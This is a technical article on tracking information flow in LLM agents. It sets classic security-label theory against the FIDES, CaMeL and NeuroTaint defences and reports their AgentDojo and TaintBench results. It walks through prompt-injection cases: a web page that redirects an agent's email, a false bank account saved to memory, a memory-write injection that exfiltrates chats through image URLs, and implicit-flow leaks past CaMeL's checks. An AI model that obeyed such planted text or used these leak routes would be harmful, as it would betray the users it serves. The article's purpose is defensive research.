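# Symbolic security labels and semantic tracking of information flow in LLM agents

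## How security labels track information, and what an LLM agent changes

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act on the world. The model processes a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a mail client, and uses the results to continue until the task is finished. Many of the texts it processes come from strangers, so the safety of an action depends on which texts affected it. Computer security researchers have studied this kind of question since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. An information-flow control system attaches a tag such as "secret" or "untrusted" to each piece of data, spreads the tags by fixed rules as programs combine data, and blocks an action when the tags on its inputs break a policy. These tags are symbolic labels because the rules don't depend on the content of the data. Semantic tracking, the newer alternative, estimates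 whether a source affected an output by comparing the meaning of the two texts, rerunning the model without the source, or taking measurements inside the model.

Security labels are used to keep secret data from unauthorised readers (confidentiality) and to stop untrusted data from affecting trusted actions (integrity). Prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that a model will read, is primarily an integrity problem. The planted text need not be secret. The harm begins when it steers the agent, and leaking private data is only one possible result. The description "Bell-LaPadula-style", after the best-known model of military secrecy, therefore fits only the confidentiality half of what labels do for agents. Current agent systems use both kinds of label. FIDES, for example, keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for everything its planner has read, according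 to the review of earlier defences in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026).

### Secrecy rules and their mirror image

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, started from the military case: one computer, many users, documents at several levels of classification. They counted as a compromise any access to information by someone without the clearance or the need to know. Their model went through several versions, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces it to two rules about a subject *s* (a running program) and an object *o* (a file, for instance), where λ stands for the secrecy label:

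- *s* may read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*): no read up.
- *s* may write *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*): no write down.

The ban on writing down is less obvious than the ban on reading up, but it makes sense once one considers software. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but keeps it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can read it. If writing down is banned, an editor running at the Secret level can write only to files at that level or above, so Harry can't read the copy without Secret clearance. The rule applies to programs rather than people because the model trusts people not to leak information. An LLM agent poses the same risk as Dick's editor, except that nobody has to tamper with it in advance, since text from a web page can make it leak data at run time.

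Sandhu also explains this strictness. A program could pass information from everything it reads to everything it writes, and we have to assume it does unless we know what the program does.

Secrecy rules alone let an unclassified program write *up* into a secret file and ruin it. To protect integrity, Biba proposed that *s* may read *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*), and may write *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*), where ω is the integrity label. A trusted program then cannot read untrusted data, and an untrusted program cannot change trusted data. These rules reverse Bell and LaPadula's, so Sandhu can fit both into a single ordering by ranking low integrity above high. Information flows only upwards in this ordering, and data that is both secret and untrusted is at the top.

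Neither the Bell-LaPadula rules nor the Biba rules suit an agent without changes. Bell-LaPadula would let the agent read any public web page and act on it, because reading a public page does not violate secrecy. Biba would forbid a trusted agent to open the page at all. An agent that browses the web therefore needs a label that changes with what it reads.

### Denning's join, and taint tracking

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the general theory. Her model has a finite set of security classes, a relation → that fixes which class may flow into which, and an operator ⊕ that combines classes. If a program computes *b* from *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the step is secure only if

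class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*).

The operator that combines labels is the join. It yields the lowest class into which all the inputs may flow, so the output carries every restriction on the inputs. A result computed from a medical record and a financial one carries both marks, and a result computed from a secret, trusted file and a public, untrusted web page is secret and untrusted. Because classes ordered in this way form a lattice, a checker needs only one label per value, however long the value's history, and a sequence of steps is secure if each step is.

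Denning allows an object's class to stay fixed or to change with its contents. The system blocks a forbidden write if the class is fixed, but otherwise performs the write and raises the class.

Dynamic taint tracking usually works in the second way. The tracker marks data as tainted when it enters at a source, copies the mark to the result of each operation that uses the data, and checks for it at a sink, an operation that could do damage. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database query. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into such a field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several US universities, lists tainting user-supplied bytes among the established defences. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024)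 gives another use of taint tracking, detecting privacy leaks in phone apps. For an agent, a source is a tool whose result may carry attacker-controlled or secret content, and a sink is a tool call with a security-relevant effect.

### The branch that does not run

Information is easy to track when a program copies it. In the following program, `page` is either 0 or 1 and comes from an untrusted source, while constants are trusted.

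```
1  a := page
2  b := 0
3  if page = 1 then b := 1
4  c := 0 * page
```

Labelling it by hand gives this:

| After line | Label | Does `page` affect the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a` is untrusted | Yes, `a` is a copy |
| 2 | `b` is trusted | No |
| 3 | `b` is untrusted | Yes, `b` now equals `page` |
| 4 | `c` is untrusted | No, `c` is always 0 |

Line 1 is an explicit flow because it transfers the value directly. Line 3 is an implicit flow. It assigns a trusted constant and copies nothing from `page`, yet afterwards anyone who knows `b` also knows `page`. Denning stresses that the flow occurs even if the assignment never runs. When `page` is 0, `b` stays 0, and that reveals the value of `page`.

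This makes trouble for a tracker that works only at run time. It can keep a label for the current branch and taint whatever the branch assigns; Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that Denning analyses, does so by giving the program counter a label of its own. But when `page` is 0 the branch assigns nothing, and `b` keeps its trusted label. Fenton found a short program in which the failure is complete:

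```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose `a` is secret. If `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, `c` stays false and public, and the last assignment sets `b` to true with a public label. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the program skips the last assignment, and `b` stays false and public. In both cases, `b` ends up equal to `a` with a public label.

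Denning's remedy relies on the program text. Before the program runs, a compiler examines the branches, finds that the first `if` could assign `c`, and inserts an instruction that raises the label of `c` whether or not the assignment happens. She also splits Fenton's program between two processes that run one after the other and share `c`. The system discards the first process's label before the second starts, and the secret leaks again unless something updates the label of `c` in between. The same kind of leak can occur when an agent saves a note in one session and reads it in another.

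### Over-tainting, and the ways back down

Line 4 of the first program shows the opposite error. Over-tainting is the spread of labels to data that the labelled input did not affect; the literature also calls it label creep or taint explosion. A cleverer checker could work out that zero times anything is zero, but no checker can catch every such case. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, explain why: a procedure that decided exactly which flows a program can produce would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in general. Their own compile-time check therefore works from the flows that the program text specifies. It rejects

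`if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`

whenever `z` may not flow to `y`, although the assignment can never run.

In practice, coarse labels probably do more harm than undecidability. Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, one of the systems Denning reviews, joined the labels of everything a process had read and put the result on whatever the process wrote. Once a process had read one secret file, all its later output counted as secret. Denning and Denning concede that mechanisms that ignore program structure in this way are easy to build, but note that they tie every input to every output "even if some outputs depend on only a subset of the inputs".

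Joins can only make labels more restrictive, so a usable system needs an authorised way to relax them. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label to permit a specified release of sensitive information. Endorsement relaxes an integrity label so that selected untrusted data can count as trusted for a defined purpose. In an early example, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) exempts trustworthy subjects from the ban on writing down, provided somebody has demonstrated that they will not leak information. For agents, the user can approve the relaxation, or a policy can approve it based on a signature. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature establishes where a document came from but does not prove that the document is safe.

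Agents would still need endorsement even with better labels. When Girrens and Wang switched on label checks in their agent, its baseline success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results to more trusted actions. Many legitimate tasks depend on passing outside data to such actions. Even if the labels were perfectly precise, the checks would still block these tasks unless the data was endorsed or the policy was relaxed.

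### The agent's loop and the supplier's page

An agent works in a loop. A controlling program sends the model a text, called the context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the context, and sends the whole text to the model again. The model therefore receives instructions and data in the same stream of natural language, which Girrens and Wang identify as the root of prompt injection. They call an injection direct if the malicious text is in the input that goes straight to the model, typically the user's prompt. In an indirect injection, the text is hidden in content that the agent reads later, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool output. The attacker then needs access only to something the agent will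 read.

When a user asks an agent to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague, the tool that reads the page is the source and the tool that sends the email is the sink.

Content from the page can appear in the body of the email, which is called explicit content propagation. If the page contains the sentence "From 1 March, invoices fall due after 14 days", the agent may write "they want paying within two weeks, starting in March". This paraphrase keeps the meaning but hardly any of the original words, so a tracker that compares strings would find little to match.

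The page can also change what the agent does without any of its content appearing in the email. Suppose the page says that payment notices should go to the finance department, so the agent looks up the finance director in the user's address book and sends the summary there instead. The address is trusted data, but the agent chose it because of the page. This implicit control influence corresponds to line 3 above, where an untrusted test controls the use of a trusted constant. It can also affect the choice of tool, for example by leading the agent to post the summary in a public channel. If it leads the agent to send no email at all, a check at the sink has nothing to inspect.

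In cross-session reuse, the effect comes later. For example, the agent saves a note with the supplier's new bank account, and next week the user asks it to pay the invoice. Girrens and Wang use a similar pair of requests, an invoice retrieved on Monday and paid on Tuesday, and observe that the attack needs no planted instruction. A false account number is enough to misdirect the payment, even when the agent follows the user's plan exactly.

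*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a prompt injection in an untrusted document or website wrote malicious instructions into the app's Memories feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the web address of an invisible image. The write to memory was an integrity failure that preceded the leak of confidential conversations.

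### What is missing at the model call

The text of the four-line program shows which inputs each output depends on. A checker can use this to leave `b` trusted after line 2, and Denning's compiler can use it to repair Fenton's example. Anyone who has an LLM's code can analyse it too, but the code doesn't show which inputs affected a particular output. It runs the same arithmetic on every context, and the model computes each word of its output from all the text before it. Formally, every output depends on every input, even one that made no difference, so the join rule always gives the output the combined label of all the inputs.

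So Sandhu's worst-case assumption about unknown programs applies again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that when a model's input combines several sources, one can currently only assume that the output carries the union of their labels. The paper describes label propagation through LLMs as an open problem. CaMeL avoids part of this problem by having a model turn the user's request into code before any untrusted text arrives, so there is a program to analyse.

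In the ordinary loop, the worst-case rule produces a context label, a single label for everything the agent's model has read so far. Once the supplier's page is in the context, that label is untrusted, and so is every later tool call. This helps with the misdirected email because the choice of recipient is marked untrusted however the page influenced it. A tracker that tagged only phrases matched to the page would have let the finance director's address pass. But the rule also marks calls that the page did not affect. If the user next asks the agent to book a meeting room for Tuesday, the booking is untrusted, though it would have been the same without the page. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that answers from trusted documents while an unneeded web result sits in its context. The answer counts as untrusted, and a tool that requires trusted input may have to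 refuse it.

Distinguishing the booking from the misdirected email requires an estimate of how the page affected the model's output. Unlike the join, this estimate can drop a label that mattered even when the input labels are correct.

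## How agent systems attach and spread labels

FIDES, an agent design that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, does not use such an estimate. It uses a context label, even though this label is often too strict, and then tries to keep untrusted text away from the model. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the company added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Google DeepMind's CaMeL has the same aim, but it attaches labels to the values in a program.

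### The context label as a running join

In a FIDES label, integrity is trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data, so the join of two confidentiality labels is the intersection of their sets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text derived from both.

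Tools attach labels to what they return. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, so an email can have a trusted date and an untrusted body. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public. Someone has to decide which fields are untrusted, and every later step depends on that decision. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the FIDES tests treat a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. This method requires a list of attacks, which nobody has outside a benchmark.

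The planner is the part of the controlling program that decides what to do with each message. FIDES's basic planner stores the conversation together with its label. In simplified form, with ⊕ for the join, it works like this:

```
history := empty;  context_label := trusted, public

for each new message m with label l:
    history := history + m
    context_label := context_label ⊕ l
    if m comes from the user or a tool:
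        send history to the model
        give its response the label context_label
    if m is a tool call from the model:
        give the call and all its arguments the label l
        run the call if the policy allows it, otherwise block it
```

A response inherits the label of everything the model has read, and a tool call inherits the label of the response that proposed it. The tool's result receives the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool may have read. An untrusted call therefore produces an untrusted result, even if the tool is perfectly reliable.

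The policy sets a limit for each tool and each argument. Suppose a call has the label ℓ and its arguments have the labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. The call passes if

ℓ ⊑ π_tool and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*,

where ⊑ means "may flow to" and each π is the most restrictive label that the policy tolerates in that position. Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. A *trusted action* policy permits a call only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, is trusted. A *permitted flow* policy lets a tool send data out only if all the recipients are allowed to read that data.

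### The supplier's page in the context

The supplier example shows what the basic planner does under a strict trusted-action policy. The user asks the agent to read the supplier's page, email a summary to a colleague, and then book a meeting room.

| Event | Its label | Context label afterwards | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the summary | trusted | trusted | |
| Agent calls `read_page` | trusted | trusted | allows |
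| Text of the page arrives | untrusted | untrusted | |
| Agent calls `send_email` to the colleague | untrusted | untrusted | blocks |
| User asks for a meeting room | trusted | untrusted | |
| Agent calls `book_room` | untrusted | untrusted | blocks |

The policy blocks an email that the user explicitly asked for. The email's body comes from the page, but the recipient and the decision to send it come from the user. The planner can't distinguish these sources because it puts the same label on every part of the call, so the call is over-tainted.

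Suppose the agent paraphrases the payment terms, translates them into French, or writes to the finance director because the page recommended it. The calls are untrusted in each case, because the rule doesn't depend on the page's wording or on how the page affected the model. Within a session, a faithful context label therefore always covers reworded content and causal influence on a tool call. A label is faithful if every text enters the context with the right label, the join covers every text, and nobody has relaxed the result. If the web tool wrongly marks the page as trusted, the planner will allow every call that follows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the machinery that spreads and enforces them, among the components on which the whole system's security depends.

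The errors of a faithful label are therefore false alarms. Suppose that after the booking, the user makes eight more requests that have nothing to do with the page, each needing one call. Ten calls now carry the untrusted label, but the page affected only one of them. As a detector of the page's influence, the label has perfect recall because it flags the one affected call, but its precision is 10% because the other nine flags are wrong. Under a strict policy, the agent also can't complete any of those nine calls by itself.

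A looser policy allows more legitimate actions but gives less protection. The policy used to test FIDES on AgentDojo allowed an email if the call was trusted or if the recipients were allowed to read the contents, with a ban on untrusted links. The supplier's page is public, so this policy would allow a link-free summary to the colleague, but it would also allow the misdirected email to the finance director. It prevents text injected into a page from making the agent send private data to outsiders, but the text can still influence which permitted recipient the agent chooses.

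### Keeping the page out of the context

The alternative is to keep the context trusted by never showing the page to the planning model. The idea comes from the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the pattern as a separation of duties. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data but can only return values, so a planted instruction that takes it over can't make it call a tool.

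When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the full version of FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The context label stays as it was. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or to the quarantined model through a tool called `query_llm`:

```
read_page(supplier_url)                      returns #page
query_llm("Summarise the terms", #page)      returns #summary
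send_email(to=colleague, body=#summary)
```

FIDES replaces `#summary` with its contents just before it sends the email. The planner chose the call and the recipient in a trusted context, so both are labeled trusted, while the body carries the page's untrusted label. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. Under that policy, the agent sends the summary and can book the meeting room afterwards. The page's recommendation about the finance department never reaches the planner, so it can't change the recipient.

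The page can still corrupt the summary. The quarantined model might obey a planted instruction to leave the summary empty or to praise the supplier, and the colleague would receive the result. The FIDES paper doesn't count such cases as successful injections because they don't change the sequence of actions or leak private data. The body still carries the correct label, so an application could display a warning or apply a stricter policy.

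Other tasks fail because the plan depends on the page. If the user asks the agent to notify whoever the page says should know about the new terms, the planner has to read the page. FIDES provides a tool for this called `inspect`, which puts the contents of a variable into the context and makes the context untrusted. The strict policy then blocks the email. FIDES's developers call such tasks data-dependent. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the tasks involving the messaging service Slack and 44% of the banking tasks.

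For some of these tasks a narrow answer is enough. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether the terms have changed, restrict the answer to yes or no, and inspect it. FIDES can record a value's type in its label and rank types by how much information they hold. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy may then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, because the page can influence the plan by at most one bit. With a list of *n* options, the limit is log₂ *n* bits per answer. An attacker who controls the page can still choose the answer, and one bit may decide whether the agent makes a payment. FIDES's developers left this option out of their tests. Garby and colleagues object that nobody inspecting a particular run can tell whether such a value was a harmless relaxation or a leak.

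When data is hidden from the planner, the policy also has to check the labels of a call's arguments, not only the label of the call. If the planner takes an account number from the supplier's page without reading it and passes it to a payment tool, the call is trusted and the account number is untrusted. The payment policy in the FIDES tests checked only the call's label, so it would let a false account number through even though FIDES had labelled the number correctly. Requiring a trusted account number would stop this attack, but the agent would then need an endorsement to pay a genuine supplier using the account number on its page.

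### CaMeL: the program comes first

CaMeL also separates a planning model from a quarantined one, but its planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. For the summary, the program could look like this:

```
page    = read_page(supplier_url)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the terms", page)
send_email(to=colleague, body=summary)
```

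A special interpreter runs the program and attaches *capabilities* to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. `summary` inherits the capabilities of `page`, whereas `colleague` comes from the user's request. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the arguments' capabilities with the policy for that tool. The quarantined model's answer receives the combined restrictions of its inputs. Everything around the call to that model is ordinary code with a label for each value, the kind of program Denning's rules were designed for.

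Kolluri and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, while a FIDES planner may inspect a result and accept the consequences. A CaMeL program can contain branches, but the planning model has to foresee them. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so that the program could carry out any instructions in the file. With the policy checks switched off, the loop let the attacker's instructions through even though the planning model had never read them.

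Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the interpreter itself. It handles simple implicit flows correctly. If a program emails an outsider the word "rich" whenever a secret account balance exceeds a threshold, the interpreter detects that the branch depends on a secret and blocks the email. But it raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so Fenton's program from the 1970s still works as an attack, with "the balance exceeds the threshold" as its secret. The program's final test reads a variable that equals the secret but is labelled public, so the interpreter sends the email.

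Another leak comes from the ordinary Python loop that runs around the interpreter and starts a new attempt after a failure. A secret can determine whether the policy stops an attempt, and the loop does not track this information. A single attempt reveals one bit, but repeated attempts with different thresholds can reveal the entire balance.

### What the proofs guarantee

CaMeL has no theorem ruling out such leaks, and Garby and colleagues report that its developers call formalisation a crucial direction for further work. FIDES's developers proved a theorem about a property called *explicit secrecy*, which requires that the final public data stay the same when only the secret data changes and the agent's sequence of steps is held fixed.

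To state this exactly, let *d* and *d′* be two states of the data that the tools can read and write, and write *d* =ₗ *d′* if they agree on everything public. Let *g* be the function that describes what the steps of a particular run, started from *d*, do to the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every *d′* with *d* =ₗ *d′*,

*g*(*d*) =ₗ *g*(*d′*).

*Noninterference* is stronger, because it lets the secret change the steps as well. For a deterministic program *P* that always finishes, it requires that

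*d* =ₗ *d′* implies *P*(*d*) =ₗ *P*(*d′*).

A one-line program separates the two properties. `balance` is secret, and `outbox` is public and initially empty:

```
if balance > 500 then outbox := "rich"
```

If the balance is 900, the program executes the assignment. In that case, the function *g* writes the constant "rich" to the outbox for any balance. If the balance is 100, the program executes nothing, and *g* changes nothing. Explicit secrecy holds in both cases. Noninterference fails because anyone who reads the outbox learns whether the balance exceeds 500.

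In this case FIDES's basic planner is stricter than its theorem. Once the model has read the balance, the whole context is secret, and the permitted-flow policy blocks an email to an outsider even if its body is a constant. But someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the balance. FIDES's developers accepted this gap because they considered full noninterference too restrictive, since it would bar the agent from using any tool that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. Their proof also treats the model as a deterministic function, although LLM output is usually partly random.

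Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference that allows for this randomness. Their small programming language for agents, LLMbda, is based on the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. An LLMbda program can send prompts to a model, run the code the model returns, make a temporary copy of a conversation, and clear a conversation. It can therefore implement the dual-LLM pattern without a special architecture. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model about the untrusted text there, and returns only the labelled answer. Each conversation has a label that covers everything the program has sent to it, and code written by a model runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

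The definition has to allow for runs that never finish, including runs that a security check stops. Let μ(*q*) be the probability that a run ends with the visible outcome *q*. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if some runs don't finish. Now take two starting situations that look the same to an observer with access level *m*, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the outcomes this observer sees. *Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* requires that some ω exists, whose probabilities also add up to at most 1, such that

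μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*.

Suppose the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.2 for one value of the secret, and 0.5 and 0.4 for another. The larger probabilities for each answer, 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", add up to 1, so a suitable ω exists. Both situations could be the same random process with different runs failing to finish. If one value of the secret gave "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other gave "no" with probability 0.9, the sum would be 1.8 and the program would violate the property. When all runs finish, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.15 in the first example.

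The outbox program also violates this property. The outbox always contains "rich" when the balance is 900 and is always empty when the balance is 100, so the larger probabilities add up to 2. If the outbox is a public conversation, LLMbda prevents the leak by stopping the run with the balance of 900, because a branch that depends on a secret may not add to a public conversation. The theorem still permits an observer to learn something from noticing that the run stopped. The rule also defeats Fenton's trick without Denning's compile-time analysis, which would be of little use for code that a model writes at runtime.

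The theorem covers every program in the language, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement. Another theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it gives no such guarantee for integrity. Tool developers must still label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

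### What labels cost on AgentDojo

In 2025, FIDES's developers tested their planners with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Model, planner and policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
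| GPT-4o, FIDES, on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The basic planner's performance collapses on the banking and Slack tasks because the policy acts on an over-tainted context label. It drops little on the travel tasks because many of them use tools that the policy permits in an untrusted context. Hiding data in variables recovers much of the lost performance, but FIDES depends on how well the model handles those variables. GPT-4o confused variable names and sometimes fetched untrusted data that it didn't need, while o1 used the variables better.

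In attacks on agents using GPT-4o, the basic planner without checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without checks carried out 21, because nothing stopped its planner from inspecting a variable and then continuing. With checks on, neither carried out any, after the developers discounted cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, such as a call that the policy had blocked.

In 2026, Garby and colleagues retested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 71% with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. No attack succeeded with the checks on in the runs that finished, 231 with GPT-5.2 and 357 with MiMo-v2.5. Without the checks, one attack out of 240 succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four out of 382 with MiMo-v2.5, so most of the protection here comes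 from separating the two models. These figures come from the developers of a competing system. The confidence intervals for task completion without attacks extend more than 20 percentage points in each direction, and many of the attacked runs never finished. The results also aren't comparable with those in the FIDES table, since the models and policies differ.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons overstate how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness. The comparisons set an agent that must avoid every policy violation against an undefended agent that may do anything, whereas careful deployments of ordinary agents ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without any human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential call completed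 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without approval. The basic planner with labels, which asks only when a call violates the policy, completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. On this measure even an imprecise label is useful, because it identifies some calls that nobody needs to check. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the alternative is a person who reads every request, but they also warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

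The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by giving its planning model the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid needless inspections. It also lets the user endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without human help. With the newer o4-mini and approvals allowed, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

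Garby and colleagues instead let the planning model write endorsements into its program before the model reads any outside data. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while its label checks were on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the agent must read a bill from a file and pay it. The attacker had replaced the bill with their own payment request. CaMeL's developers had seen the same attack in their tests and placed it outside their threat model. Without the endorsement, the label check blocks the genuine bill as well as the attacker's, because both arrive in the same untrusted file.

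## What the benchmark comparison measured

AgentDojo scores an agent by the attacks it resists and the tasks it completes. A comparison published in April 2026 instead measured how well NeuroTaint, a semantic tracker, and FIDES could tell whether untrusted content had affected a tool call. On a scale from 0 to 1, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. The claim that symbolic labels perform poorly in LLM agents rests mainly on this result. NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison, built the benchmark, and set up FIDES as the baseline.

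NeuroTaint audits an agent's run after it finishes. It keeps a provenance graph of tool calls and memory operations, and for each sink call it searches the arguments for source content, copied or reworded. If it finds none, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

### What counts as a flow in TaintBench

The benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source frameworks for building agents, including AutoGen, LangGraph and browser-use. Each scenario pairs a source, such as web search, document retrieval or a memory store, with a sink, a tool that sends email, runs code, writes files or posts data to the web. In the 200 positive scenarios, attacker-controlled content from the source should reach the sink's arguments or influence the agent's decision to call it. In the 200 negative scenarios, the agent may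 use both tools, but the source shouldn't count as a cause of the sink call. For example, it would be a negative case if an agent read a supplier's page and then booked a meeting room for an unrelated reason.

These labels describe what a scenario's design implies, which may differ from what happens in a particular run. In conventional software, the label follows from the code. The paper on an older, unrelated program-analysis benchmark, also called *TaintBench*, contains a short example program that stores a value from a source in one slot of an array and the word "Hello" in another. A good tool should report a leak when the program sends out the source's value but not when it sends out "Hello", and readers can check the answer in the code. Labeling agent scenarios requires human judgment. Two of NeuroTaint's developers independently reviewed all 400 scenario templates and a sample of runs,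 and settled disagreements by considering whether the sink call should need the source.

That judgement can be uncertain, as in six negative scenarios where the model could have produced the sink's content from general knowledge. Suppose a web page says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the agent's report repeats it. The benchmark labels this "no propagation", although the model may well have taken the fact from the page in that run.

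The agents in the main test used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The developers ran each scenario five times and counted it as flagged if the detector raised an alarm in at least three runs. They then calculated three scores from the number of correct alarms (*C*), false alarms (*F*) and misses (*M*):

- precision = *C* / (*C* + *F*)
- recall = *C* / (*C* + *M*)
- F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*)

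NeuroTaint raised 187 correct alarms and 16 false ones, and missed 13 flows. FIDES raised 108 correct alarms and 106 false ones, and missed 92 flows.

### Near-ties on two older benchmarks

The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, and on ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools. InjecAgent has a basic version with about 1,170 scenarios and an enhanced version with about 1,200. The developers used only the 79 of ToolEmu's 144 cases that resemble injections.

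| Benchmark | NeuroTaint: precision / recall / F1 | FIDES: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, basic | 1.000 / 0.989 / 0.994 | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.997 / 0.999 |
| ToolEmu, 79 cases | 0.623 / 0.974 / 0.760 | 0.623 / 0.974 / 0.760 |
| TaintBench | 0.921 / 0.935 / 0.928 | 0.505 / 0.540 / 0.522 |

The labels explain part of the difference. InjecAgent and ToolEmu count a case as positive if the agent's action is unsafe, whereas TaintBench does so if content propagates. The summary that the user asked the agent to send would be positive on TaintBench, although sending it is harmless. An agent that misreads its user and deletes the wrong file acts unsafely with no attacker involved. NeuroTaint treats the two older benchmarks as supplementary for this reason and warns against reading the table as a single ranking.

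InjecAgent, as scored here, also probably contained no safe cases that a detector could wrongly flag. Both detectors have a precision of 1.000 on both versions, so they raised virtually no false alarms in over 2,300 scenarios. Yet the same FIDES baseline flagged more than half of the negative cases on TaintBench. The developers don't report how many safe cases InjecAgent had. If it had none, a program that always raises an alarm would score 1.000, and a near-tie at 0.99 would provide almost no evidence about how well the detectors track information flow.

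ToolEmu contains safe cases. Their number can be calculated from the reported scores, which fit only one set of whole numbers: 38 correct alarms, 23 false alarms, one miss and 17 safe cases left alone. An alarm on all 79 cases would score 0.66. Both systems score somewhat higher, but the benchmark can't show which is better.

### Where the errors fall

The published results divide TaintBench into 13 families. The table below combines three families of copied text and shows the number of alarms in each group. An alarm is correct in the positive groups and a mistake in the negative groups.

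| Group | Scenarios | NeuroTaint alarms | FIDES alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | | |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Content matched in fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline rewording | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Trusted source or unlabelled tool | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
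| **Negative** | | | |
| Source and sink without a flow | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Shared clean scenarios | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap of topic only | 14 | 14 | 9 |
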